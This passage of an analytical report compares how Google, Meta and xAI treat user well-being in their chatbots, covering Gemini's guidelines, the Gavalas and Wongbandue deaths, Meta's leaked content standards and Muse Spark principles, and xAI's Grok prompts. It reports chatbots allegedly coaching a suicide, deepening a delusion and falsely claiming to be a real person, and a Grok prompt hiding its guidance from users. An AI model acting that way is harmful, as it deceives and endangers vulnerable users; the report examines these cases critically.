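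One advantage of a steerable tool for well-being is that users can steer it toward their own long-term goals. Someone who wants to learn Spanish could tell Gemini to withhold translations until she has tried the sentence herself, and under Google's rules it should comply. This is a simple version of what Laukkonen and colleagues call consented guidance. But it works only for people who foresee the problem and think to ask, and people who are becoming dependent on a chatbot may be the least likely to do either.

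Google also wants Gemini to be "genuine, curious, warm, and vibrant", and fun as well as useful. Warmth can improve a conversation on every theory of well-being, but it can also make a chatbot harder to give up. Anthropic's constitution calls for care and warns against reliance that does not serve the person, whereas Google's approach page has no such warning. Google invites users to rate responses and relies on a global network of raters to train and test Gemini. A user's rating records whether that person liked an answer, which is the kind of short-term signal that Gabriel and colleagues had warned against treating as the whole aim.

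Google cites the paper near the end of the page as one of the hundreds it publishes each year, "sharing learnings that may help other researchers". It presents the paper as research for other scientists, not as a rule for Gemini. The same paragraph also mentions better training methods and what Google is learning about ethical challenges, so the paper may have informally influenced the product, though the two pages don't show that it did.

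### The worked examples

In one of the page's five examples, a user asks how to do the Tide Pod challenge, an internet dare to swallow a capsule of laundry detergent. Gemini should describe the challenge in general terms and give information about the risks, but leave out detailed instructions.

People can swallow a laundry capsule without instructions, so information about the risks probably protects the user more than the refusal does. The user did not ask for this information, and offering it is the closest the page comes to promoting the user's good. It resembles an appeal to ideal preferences, because the information might change what the user wants. But Gemini offers it because the activity is dangerous, and Google does not ask Gemini to volunteer useful facts about less dramatic risks, such as sleeping too little for a month.

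Gemini should also depart from the request when a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake. It should first explain warmly why the claim is false, then say that some people believe it and give their popular arguments. But if a user asks for a letter about how lower taxes can support communities, Gemini should simply write it. When a user uploads an article for summary, Gemini should not add new information or value judgements.

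The difference seems to be that Google lets Gemini correct users' factual errors but not their values. The moon-landing example could be a sign that Google counts knowledge among the things that are good for people. A desire theory of well-being would explain the example equally well, because most people want their beliefs to be true. So would a concern for public relations, because a chatbot that argues for a hoax embarrasses its maker.

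The remaining example is a question about whether North Dakota or South Dakota is better. Gemini should point out that people disagree, offer a range of relevant information, and perhaps ask a follow-up question to check that the answer met the user's needs. Gemini would probably treat the woman with the free Saturday evening the same way, setting out the case for the comedy, the stamps and the visit to her friend, then asking what she is in the mood for. That respects her choice, but asking about her mood favours the comedy over the visit.

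### The Gavalas lawsuit

On 4 March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court in California over the death of his son Jonathan, who had killed himself in October 2025 at 36. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* that it was the first case of its kind to target Gemini. The following account is the family's, and Google disputes part of it.

While going through a divorce, Jonathan Gavalas turned to Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games. He spoke to a voice version of it as his "AI wife" and came to believe that it was conscious and being held in a warehouse near Miami's airport. In late September 2025 he went there with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, but no truck came. According to the complaint, as summarised in *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* (Jones, 2026), Gemini told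 him days later that he could leave his body and join it in the digital world, and coached him through his suicide.

The family's lawyers argue that what happened "was not a malfunction" (Fortune, 2026). They allege that Google built Gemini never to break character, to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency", and to treat a user's distress as material for a story.

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says the company designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. It says Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It adds that Google's models generally do well in such conversations, but "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". A spokesperson told TIME that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role play. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said the remark about imperfection was a fitting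 response to a bad recipe but not to a death. According to O'Brien, Edelson also said it was unclear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached Google's human reviewers.

If Gemini did coach a suicide, it broke a rule that Google had published more than a year earlier. In that case, Google needed a model that followed the existing rule, and a better rule would not have helped in that last conversation.

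The guidelines apply less clearly to the preceding weeks. According to the complaint, as reported by TIME, Gemini sent Gavalas the message "Our bond is the only thing that's real." Nothing on the list clearly forbids that sentence, which contains no instructions for self-harm, no gore and no medical error. If Gavalas had asked for a role play, as Google's description suggests, Gemini was following his directions, which the approach page makes its top priority. Google's defence also relies on individual messages, but a chatbot can state that it is an AI and give out a hotline number many times in a conversation that otherwise draws the person deeper into a delusion.

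In Google's favour, the complaint does not show what would have happened to Gavalas without Gemini. He was already in distress, and people develop delusions without chatbots. Banning romantic role play for adults would also take a harmless pastime from many users to protect a few. But Google has no stated policy on such role play, and it could adopt one that stops short of a ban.

The legal argument is largely about whether Gemini's words are a product or speech. MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026) reports that in June the plaintiffs argued Gemini's words are not speech. They also argued that the US Constitution's First Amendment gives no company a right to sell a dangerous design just because it imitates human language. Google argued in a July filing that nobody can sue over a "hazard" in words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose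 model, or over editorial judgments about when Gemini should refuse, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026).

Google describes the limits on Gemini as safeguards for the user on its approach page, while its lawyers describe Gemini's refusals in court as editorial judgments. The descriptions are compatible, since a newspaper that leaves the method out of a report on a suicide makes an editorial judgment to protect its readers. But lawyers choose such arguments to win, so the filing is poor evidence of what Google thinks is good for users.

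### The April 2026 statement on mental health

Five weeks after the family sued, Google published its most detailed public account of how Gemini should treat vulnerable people, *An update on our mental health work*, by a clinical director and the vice president for trust and safety (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026). The update expresses the belief that responsible AI can play a positive role in people's "mental well-being". The two rule pages do not use the word "well-being". KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* (2026) pointed out that the update does not mention the lawsuits.

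Most of the statement is about crises. When a conversation suggests that someone may need mental health information, Gemini displays a panel headed "Help is available", which Google redesigned with clinical experts. If Gemini recognises a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, it offers a simpler interface with one-touch options to call, text or chat with a crisis line, or visit its website. These options stay visible for the rest of the conversation. Google wants Gemini's replies to avoid validating urges to self-harm and to encourage people to seek help. Google also promised $30 million over three years to crisis hotlines around the world, and $4 million to expand its work with ReflexAI, whose simulated conversations train crisis staff and volunteers.

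According to CTV News, the family's lawsuit asks for a requirement that Gemini end conversations involving self-harm, a ban on AI systems that present themselves as sentient, and mandatory referral to crisis services when users express suicidal thoughts. Google's new interface meets much of the demand for referrals, but it keeps conversations about self-harm open, with help in view, instead of ending them. That may be the better choice, because a person in crisis who loses the chat may also lose the only prompt to call someone. Google's statement contains no general rule against claims of sentience.

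Google has trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs, and to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact". This extends the moon-landing example to users' beliefs about their own lives. With a man in Gavalas's position, Gemini should presumably take his loneliness seriously and tell him plainly that there is no robot in the truck. The approach page, which has a rule against judging a user's point of view, does not hint at this rule about false beliefs.

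Google published no test results with the announcement, so outsiders could not tell from it how often the safeguards work. Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics programme at Santa Clara University, told KQED he wanted proof that developers use clinically validated guidelines. He also asked who makes the decision when a crisis arises. Jennifer King, a fellow at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, considered the safeguards necessary but thought companies could have anticipated some of the harm. She blamed part of the harm on chatbots' built-in agreeableness.

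### Dependence, for minors and for adults

The last part of the statement lists existing protections for minors. Gemini should not act like a companion to them, or claim to be human or to have human attributes. To prevent emotional dependence, it should avoid language that "simulates intimacy or expresses needs". Gemini also has safeguards against encouraging bullying.

These protections are the closest match in Google's public rules to the 2024 paper, since a chatbot that tells users it missed them is expressing a need. But Manzini, Gabriel and their co-authors meant their advice against encouraging dependence to cover adults too, while Jones Bell and Richardson state it only for minors. CTV News left out this restriction and reported the protections as if Google had trained Gemini to avoid intimacy with everyone. The mistake is easy to make because the restriction is in the section's heading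 and opening sentence.

The rules for adults are related but weaker. In acute situations, Google gives priority to "human connection", meaning contact with real-world help. The rule on false beliefs might stop Gemini from agreeing that it is a conscious prisoner. But none of Google's published rules for adults clearly covers someone who is dependent on Gemini without being deluded or suicidal, such as a woman who knows it is software but has stopped seeing her friends because it is easier company.

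One defence of the difference is that adults may choose their own company, and a firm that steered them away from a chatbot they enjoy would be paternalistic. This is a good reason not to ban companionship or limit an adult's hours, but a poor one for leaving out the rule on language. Training Gemini never to tell adults that it needs them would restrict Google's own product. It would limit the choices only of users who ask for such talk in a story, and Google could make an exception for them.

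Another possible explanation is legal. Jones reported that shortly before the Gavalas family sued, Google and Character.AI, a maker of chatbot characters, had agreed to settle a case over the death of a Florida teenager. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case about social media addiction. Experts told KQED that while federal regulation was lacking, court rulings seemed to be the most effective way to bring about such measures. A public promise to protect adults from dependence would also give plaintiffs like Joel Gavalas a standard to hold Google to. This is a guess about motives, and Google may also protect adults in ways it has not published.

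Stated protections may fail in practice, even for minors. In November 2026 lawyers sued Google on behalf of a girl who was 13 when she began using Gemini heavily on a school laptop, through AI Mode in Google Search. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), written by her lawyers, alleges that she was soon exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The lawyers say Gemini told her that she had several severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. The suit relies partly on a California law on companion chatbots that took effect in 2026.

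The case also shows a limit to the two pages from 2024, which Google wrote for the Gemini app. AI Mode runs on the same family of models but reaches people through search, and the girl's lawyers say she never went looking for a chatbot. Other parents have since asked a federal court to order Gemini removed from classroom products that more than 150 million students use, according to *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms* (Stanciuc, 2026). Common Sense Media (2025), which reviews technology for families, had already rated the teen version of Gemini high risk and judged it to be the adult version with extra safety features.

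### Manipulation in Google's safety research

Google's safety researchers do have a concept, harmful manipulation, that protects adults as well as children. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) distinguished it from beneficial persuasion. Beneficial persuasion uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest, while harmful manipulation exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. In its example, one model gives a person facts that help them make a healthcare decision that improves their well-being, and another uses fear to push them into a decision that damages their health.

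The distinction concerns both how a person makes a choice and how the choice turns out. It fits ideal preferences fairly well, because the good model leaves the person better informed. But "their own interest" plays the same role as "serve you well" on the approach page, and Google DeepMind illustrates it with health, the least controversial case. The concept also requires a trick, so it doesn't cover a user who comes to rely too much on a chatbot that is pleasant, truthful and always available.

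Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on harmful manipulation, which covers threat models, tests of the model's abilities and independent external testing. Google classes manipulation as misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which suggests a concern with people who would use Gemini to manipulate others. An ordinary user who is growing too fond of Gemini fits poorly under this heading, because nobody is misusing the model. A separate alignment assessment looks for cheating, overreach and "specification gaming", in which a model follows the literal instructions for a task but defeats its purpose. A chatbot that earned high ratings by making people dependent on it would be doing something similar.

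### The theory that fits Google's rules

Together, these texts best fit a desire theory that takes requests at face value, plus a short list of harms that no request can override. Google describes good service as following directions, measures it partly by ratings, and treats refusals as something to reduce. Gemini departs from a request when it involves danger, crisis or plain falsehood. Otherwise, Google gives it no reason to ask whether an adult would be better off with something else. The rules for adults are close to a pure list of harms, and the protections for minors go a little further by naming a relationship to avoid.

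The exceptions could support an objective list theory instead, because Google protects life, health and true belief even when a user would rather do without them. But a desire theorist can justify refusing a sincere request for suicide instructions, since a person in a crisis often wants something they would reject when calmer. The exceptions are also too few to describe a good life. They omit friendship, for example, except where a vulnerable person needs human support.

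A more serious objection is that Google may have no theory of well-being. A hardware shop owner who sells people what they ask for and locks up the poisons believes that customers' lives are their own affair, not that a good life consists of getting hardware. The phrase "steerable tool" supports this reading, as does Google's reluctance to have Gemini express opinions. If the reading is right, Google is silent about well-being out of restraint, which a company with billions of users might reasonably prefer to a theory of the good life.

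The comparison with a shop becomes weaker as Gemini improves. Google describes Gemini as turning from a chatbot into a personal assistant that knows the user's preferences and acts on their behalf. A shop assistant who knew a customer's habits and talked warmly with him at home late into the night would be doing more than selling him goods. Google's managers may still have no view about what is good for a user, but Gemini has to respond to the user, and under the published rules it would treat what the user asks for as good for them until they were in danger. Google's instructions to its raters would be better evidence of whether the company intends this.

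## Meta's internal content standards for its chatbots

Google has not published its instructions to raters. Part of a comparable document from Meta became public on 14 August 2025, when Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described a leaked copy in two stories. The stories later helped him and a colleague win a Pulitzer Prize, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* has the text of both.

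"GenAI: Content Risk Standards" ran to more than 200 pages and gave sample prompts with acceptable and unacceptable responses. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved it. Employees and contractors used it to build and train the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on the company's platforms. Willison (2025) commented on the leak in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* and counted such documents among the best guides to how these systems can be expected to behave.

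Meta has not released the full text, so outsiders know only the passages that reporters chose to quote. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, so the quotations are reliable and give strong evidence of what it allowed. They are weak evidence that Meta left well-being out, because reporters look for alarming passages and have little reason to quote one about users' long-term interests. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, complained of a "selective view" when Horwitz reported on the company's internal papers about fraudulent advertising a few months later, but Horwitz reported no such complaint about the chatbot rules.

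### What "acceptable" meant

Meta warned its staff in the document that acceptable outputs were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz said this meant Meta would not adjust the model to eliminate answers that were a little unfortunate but still acceptable.

Meta's standards show which harms to users the company thought serious enough to train against. It would be unfair to treat their examples as Meta's idea of what is good for users. Similarly, a city can permit ugly houses without endorsing them, but if its building code permitted bedrooms with no way out in a fire, residents would learn something about which dangers the council took seriously.

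The standards only help raters rule out unacceptable answers, so they can't show what Meta was aiming for. Something else, such as the rater's own taste or users' reactions, has to determine which of the remaining answers the model learns to give. If Meta had a view of what is good for users, it probably belonged in those other criteria, which Horwitz's excerpts do not include.

### Whom the rules protected

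The provision that caused the most outrage allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. According to *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* (Jackson, 2025), the standards banned describing sexual actions to a child during role play and describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

The two bans protected children from the most explicit language, and perhaps protected Meta from prosecution. The permission served none of the child's interests. Hardly anyone thinks that a child's requests settle what is good for the child, so the fact that some teenagers ask for such conversations doesn't justify allowing them. A desire theorist would have to ask what the child would want with an adult's knowledge. Meta also based its rules on wording, when much of the danger is in the relationship. A 13-year-old could fall in love with a chatbot over months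 of conversation without it ever using banned language.

Meta's standards also allowed false medical information. In one example, a chatbot could tell someone that doctors typically treat stage 4 colon cancer with healing crystals. According to the document, the claim was obviously incorrect but permitted, because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". Meta did forbid Meta AI to give definitive legal, medical or financial advice in words such as "I recommend", a rule that, read literally, would stop it from recommending even a real treatment.

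The ban on definitive advice may protect users who would otherwise trust a chatbot over a doctor, and it may also protect Meta from lawsuits. The lack of an accuracy rule seems to benefit no one except the staff who would have had to enforce one. A patient who gives up chemotherapy for crystals is worse off on every theory of well-being. A more innocent explanation is that Meta treated accuracy as a question of quality and left it to other teams and documents. When the company described its guidelines in 2026, it did list "response quality" separately from safety. Even so, a contractor who looked up the crystals answer in these standards would have found that it was allowed, whereas Google's public guidelines forbid such claims.

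Meta was more careful about false stories concerning famous people, possibly because a public figure can sue for libel. Meta AI could write an article alleging that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, but only if it explicitly stated that the claim was untrue. Horwitz mentions no such condition for the cancer example, beyond the general warning about inaccuracy at the start of a chat.

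The provision on protected groups banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that "demean" people on the basis of characteristics such as race. If a user asked, Meta AI could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to Jackson, the standards prohibited language that would "dehumanize" people, such as calling them monkeys.

This rule gives users what they ask for and protects the people under attack only from the worst language. Many of those people are also among Meta's billions of users, so the company cannot treat one user's request as the good of users in general. The person asking may not benefit either. A student who has to rebut the argument in class can use the paragraph, but someone wondering whether the claim is true gets a one-sided case for a falsehood. On an objective-list theory of well-being that includes knowledge,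 that person is worse off, however satisfied they feel.

Evelyn Douek, who studies online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material. She distinguished between a platform letting a user post troubling material and the platform producing it itself. Meta had accepted that distinction elsewhere in the document. Horwitz told Hendrix he was fairly sure that a user could post a sexualised fan picture of the singer Taylor Swift that Meta AI had to refuse to generate.

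### Meta's reply and the senators' letters

Stone told Reuters that the passages on minors were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them, which it did only after Reuters asked about them that month. He said Meta's policies already prohibited both content that sexualises children and sexual role play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent.

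The passages look deliberate, though a mistake is possible because senior staff can approve a 200-page document without reading every example. They consisted of a general rule, examples on both sides of it and a separate threshold at age 13, so somebody had thought about where the line should be. Horwitz also stressed to Hendrix that this was an operational document for training the model, not a loose discussion of possible rules.

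Meta had not revised the other passages Reuters had flagged, and it still allowed chatbots to give false information and to have romantic role play with adults. It did not comment on the examples about race and the British royal. It also declined to provide the updated document, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted passages.

Two US senators asked Meta for more information. The day after the stories appeared, Hawley (2025), a Republican who chaired a Senate subcommittee on crime, announced an investigation in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. He demanded every draft and version of the standards by 19 September, along with records of who had changed them and why. He also asked how long the rules had been in effect.

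Markey (2025), a Democrat, wrote to Meta on 8 September urging it to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether. He asked for a copy of the standards and an explanation of how examples got into them. He also pointed out that the standards repeatedly gave examples of chatbots talking to children, even though Meta says it bars children from its platforms.

Markey's last question is the most relevant to well-being. He had asked Meta in 2023 whether it had studied the social and emotional impact of chatbots on younger users, and he said the company had ignored the question. He thought Meta was either hiding such research or had done none. If it had done none, its staff decided which conversations were acceptable without any evidence of their own about how those conversations affected teenagers.

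### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Horwitz's other story was about Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey whom friends called Bue. He was 76 and had never recovered his mental focus after a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was getting lost in his own neighbourhood, and his wife had booked a dementia screening. On Facebook Messenger he came across "Big sis Billie", a chatbot character that Meta itself had adapted from an earlier one based on the model and television star Kendall Jenner.

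The exchange was about a thousand words long. According to Reuters, which saw the transcript, Bue told the chatbot that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he never asked for romantic role play. The chatbot professed feelings for him and proposed a meeting. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it assured him that it was. It then gave him a New York address and a door code. On 25 March his family spent the day trying to keep him at home, but he set off in the dark to catch a train. He fell near a car park, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

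Meta declined to comment on the death. It also would not explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people or start romantic conversations with users.

Horwitz acknowledged that the fall was partly bad luck, and a man in Bue's condition might have come to harm on some other errand. Messenger displayed a warning that AI had generated the messages, with "AI" in small type under the character's name. But the chatbot's first few texts pushed the warning off the screen, while a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, stayed beside the picture. Horwitz mentions a New York law that requires chatbots to disclose what they are at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Repeated reminders might have helped Bue more than a single warning.

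Horwitz found no restriction in the standards on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing meetings. This finding is more useful than most of his excerpts because it covers the whole document. Billie's invitations broke no rule that Horwitz could find, whereas Gemini allegedly broke a published rule in the case of Jonathan Gavalas. Four months after Bue's death, a Reuters reporter tested Meta's characters and found that they still flirted, often suggested meeting in person and claimed to be real.

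Even if we take users' requests at face value, a desire theory does not justify the chatbot's conduct, because Bue had not asked for a romance. He came to want to visit a woman who did not exist, and nothing Meta offered could satisfy that desire. A hedonist might count the pleasure Bue got from the messages in their favour, but Bue could have enjoyed a pleasant conversation without being given a false address.

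Bue's family did not object to AI companions in general. His daughter Julie said the chatbot seemed to be giving him what he wanted to hear, which she could accept, "but why did it have to lie?" His widow, Linda, thought a companion might help older people out of depression but saw no reason for the flirting. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, also saw nothing inherently bad in using a chatbot to rant or get advice without judgement. The nonprofit where she now works has published guidelines on chatbots for children, which advise against bots that pretend to be real people or claim a special connection with the user. If Meta had barred its chatbots from pretending to be real people when talking to adults, Bue could still have talked to Billie, and adults could still have asked for a fictional romance.

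### Zuckerberg's case for AI friends

A month after Bue died, Zuckerberg argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that products of this kind would be good for people. He said that most people have far fewer friends than they would like. He thought AI companions "probably" would not replace human relationships, but that they would add to people's social lives once the technology improved and the stigma faded. Markey quotes another podcast remark from that spring, in which Zuckerberg predicted that everyone without a human therapist would have an AI one.

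The excerpts from the standards contain no positive claims like these about what benefits users. The argument about friendship starts from people's unsatisfied desire for more friends. Whether a chatbot satisfies that desire depends on what they want. If a lonely man wants somebody to come to his birthday dinner, a chatbot that remembers the date does little to satisfy him. If talking to it cheers him up, a hedonist would still count that as a benefit. Someone who includes friendship on an objective list of goods because friends care about each other would say that he still has no friend.

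Zuckerberg also predicted that society would in time find "the vocabulary" to explain why such relationships are valuable. He was therefore confident of their value before he or anyone else could explain it. He may have been relying on revealed preferences, assuming that if people keep talking to companions, the companions must be doing them some good. People do often value things before they can explain why, but continued use doesn't prove benefit, since Bue also kept talking to Billie and an addict keeps taking Parfit's drug.

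Two anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded product managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously on digital companions, and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment. The complaint could reflect concern for users as well as for Meta's business, since a boring companion is of little use to a lonely person or to the company. It suggests that Zuckerberg thought too many restrictions would make the chatbots worse for users, although the standards placed few on romance.

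Meta has since adopted a broader slogan, "personal superintelligence for everyone". In 2025 it formed Meta Superintelligence Labs with the goal of delivering on that promise, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). By September 2026 Meta was working on personal agents to act for users around the clock and "help you achieve your goals", according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026).

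This wording follows desire theory in treating the user's own goals as the standard. Goals are a better guide to well-being than return visits because people's goals can conflict with their habits, as the Spanish learner's do. The slogan is less helpful for someone like Bue, whose goal that evening was to reach New York.

### Teenagers and their parents in 2026

Several of Meta's changes for teenagers in 2026 gave parents a larger role. In July the company said it would alert parents when a teenager's conversations with its AI suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (2026). In October it added supervision to the Meta AI app. Parents can see which topics their children have asked about but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson's *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Expands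 AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that the tools are available worldwide and let parents restrict what teenagers do in the app.

Showing parents the topics of a chat but not the transcript is a reasonable compromise. A 16-year-old with a question about sexuality has an interest in privacy and, if a parent will read every word, may not ask anyone. But a list of topics would not have exposed the behaviour Meta's standards once allowed. A parent who saw "relationships" on the list could not tell whether the chatbot had given advice about a classmate or offered to be the child's boyfriend. Supervision also depends on a parent with the time and inclination to look, so it cannot replace rules for the chatbot's behaviour.

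In August, Meta also announced an agreement with 51 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes the agreement as extending the company's work to support teenagers and give parents more control, and calls on TikTok and YouTube to join.

Meanwhile, hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex, according to a WIRED finding reported in *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026). Such tests could help Meta set better limits for its own products. But these subjects are typical of a harm list, and a chatbot could handle all three well and still take up most of a teenager's evenings.

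### Principles for the Muse Spark models

Meta changed how it writes rules in April 2026, when it released a new model called Muse Spark. Earlier models had learned to handle scenarios one by one, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). For Muse Spark, the company turned its guidelines into testable principles and trained the model on the reasons for them, so that it could handle unanticipated situations.

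The Content Risk Standards appear to be a product of the older method, since they give sample prompts and verdicts. A list of examples gives a model little help with a confused old man who asks whether the chatbot is real, if the list doesn't cover such a case. A model that had learned why deception harms people could apply that reasoning to him. But the change does not guarantee better treatment, which depends on the principles and reasons Meta chose.

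Meta has published only summaries of its internal standards. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, also from April 2026, describes tests of the model against an "internal behavior specification" on matters such as honesty, privacy, harm aversion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When two copies of Muse Spark conversed with each other, they often produced talk of constraint and longing. Meta warned that such themes could lead users to believe that the model was conscious and suffering, which could affect their "wellbeing". Gavalas had held a similar belief about Gemini.

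A fuller summary followed in July, in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The principles fall into five groups:

- The model must remain open to oversight and correction by Meta.
- It must avoid contributing to unaccountable concentrations of power, and must not state as fact what it does not hold to be true.
- It should follow the instructions of the parties it serves, and serve them diligently and in good faith.
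- It should follow Meta's instructions for the particular product.
- It should show certain virtues: honesty, respect for norms and agreements, "fidelity", which means faithfulness to users' informed preferences, and "beneficence", which means care for the well-being of everyone its actions affect.

The last group covers much more than harms to avoid. Fidelity concerns users' *informed* preferences, which are part of what philosophers mean by ideal preferences, so it commits Meta to more than doing what users ask. Beneficence explicitly includes well-being, although Meta does not define the term in the summary. Together, these two principles would give the model a reason to mention the job applicant's late nights. Honesty, which Meta defines as including non-deception, would rule out telling Bue that Billie was real. Meta had another model interview Muse Spark 1.1 about its own nature 84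 times, and Muse Spark 1.1 never claimed to be human.

The evaluation report also gives some idea of how Meta interprets the two virtues in practice. Its examples of failures of fidelity mostly concern carrying out tasks, such as not following instructions faithfully or taking an irreversible step because somebody "confirmed" it. The second example implies that a user's yes does not always settle what the user prefers, which applies the idea of informed preferences. But Meta describes failures of beneficence as shortfalls in "good-faith service", which could mean little more than doing a job properly. Neither description mentions loneliness or dependence.

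Meta also recognises that its principles can conflict. It built about 1,400 test scenarios from such conflicts and from cases at the edge of a single principle. In 797 of them, two principles competed and Meta required no single answer. If a user wants to talk to a companion chatbot all night, following the user's instructions could easily conflict with caring for the user. Leaving such cases to the model's judgement may be wise, since the right answer depends on the person, but then even the full text might not settle how the model should treat that user.

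The instructions for particular products could matter more. A character like Big sis Billie needs a personality, a way of opening conversations and some policy on flirting, and the general principles cover none of these. Meta requires Muse Spark both to follow product instructions and to care about well-being, so a companion's effect on a lonely user may depend largely on instructions that Meta has not published.

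## xAI's published prompts for Grok and its companion characters

xAI has published many of its instructions for Grok, whereas Meta keeps the instructions for its chatbot characters private. In August 2025, xAI's website also exposed a set of instructions for the companions and other characters that Grok can play. xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 in connection with its acquisition by SpaceX, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The company still treats the two names as interchangeable.

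### Why xAI began to publish

In May 2025, Grok posted unprompted replies about "white genocide" on X. According to techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on. The Future of Life Institute says an earlier unauthorised change had led to political censorship.

Igor Babuschkin of xAI wrote in a post about an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone that the company left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. The post has since disappeared, but Willison (2026) quotes it. Babuschkin's reason is about accountability, but openness also benefits users directly, since they can judge a chatbot's answers better if they know how its developer has instructed it. However, a company can publish its prompts without having any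 view about what else is good for its users.

xAI kept its promise unevenly. It posted its July 2025 fix for the searches for Musk's opinions within days, as Willison (2025) recorded. But it had never posted the line it blamed for that month's antisemitic replies, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are "politically correct".

A year later, users discovered that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, could upload an entire folder from their computers to the company. One user reported that it had uploaded their passwords and private documents. Musk promised to delete the data, and xAI released all of the tool's code, including its prompts, about a day after the backlash began. Willison presumed that the company wanted to regain users' trust. In both years xAI published prompts in response to a scandal, which may be why it did not keep publishing them regularly at other times.

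### How current the repository is

xAI appears to have updated its published prompts less regularly than the Future of Life Institute reported. The institute recorded xAI's promise of regular updates in its summer 2025 survey, and in November it reported that the company was making them. But in late October, xAI's page on GitHub, which hosts the repository, still gave 2 September as the date of the last update. At the end of May 2026, the *grok-prompts* page on the tracking site SourcePulse put the latest change six months earlier, around the end of November 2025. xAI had released Grok 4.1 that month, so the last known update may have been for that model.

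Grok 4.20 was available in the consumer apps by April 2026, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). xAI's prompt repository had not been updated since November, so it almost certainly lacked that model's prompt. This is a simpler explanation for why Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to publish its chat prompts. He was right at that point, although the survey was roughly right about the situation in November.

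The repository is therefore mainly evidence about Grok in 2025. Evidence about 2026 has to come from people who get the model to output its prompt. The model can garble or invent that text, so it helps to compare each extracted prompt with wording that xAI has confirmed.

### Truth-seeking and scepticism

Musk promotes Grok as an AI that tells the truth. When xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026, he called it "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In the first prompts it published, xAI described Grok as "extremely skeptical". By July 2025 it was telling Grok to find sources representing all sides of a controversy, to assume that subjective views in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

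These lines come closest in the prompts to stating a positive aim for users. Accurate answers are good for nearly everyone who asks, both on a desire theory of well-being and on an objective list theory that includes knowledge. Elsewhere, xAI writes of building tools that help people understand events by sorting through inaccurate or biased material, so it seems to expect users to gain understanding as well as entertainment.

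However, this truthfulness concerns the world rather than the user. An honest friend might tell a job applicant who has been up until four every night that his covering letter is getting worse because he is tired. The prompt includes detailed advice on whom to distrust about politics, but it doesn't cover when Grok should be frank with people about themselves.

One version of the line about biased media included the phrase "No need to repeat this to the user". Someone who asked Grok about a tax reform could get an answer shaped by a general distrust of the press without knowing it. Publishing the prompt helped only users who read code repositories. The phrase is missing from a copy of the Grok 4 prompt that circulated in December 2025, although xAI still told Grok not to mention its guidelines unless a user explicitly asked.

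xAI's fix for Grok consulting Musk's posts was better for users. The company told the model that its responses must come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Whatever theory of well-being they hold, people who want to make up their own minds have an interest in not being given Musk's opinion as if it were Grok's.

### Criminal intent, good intent and adult users

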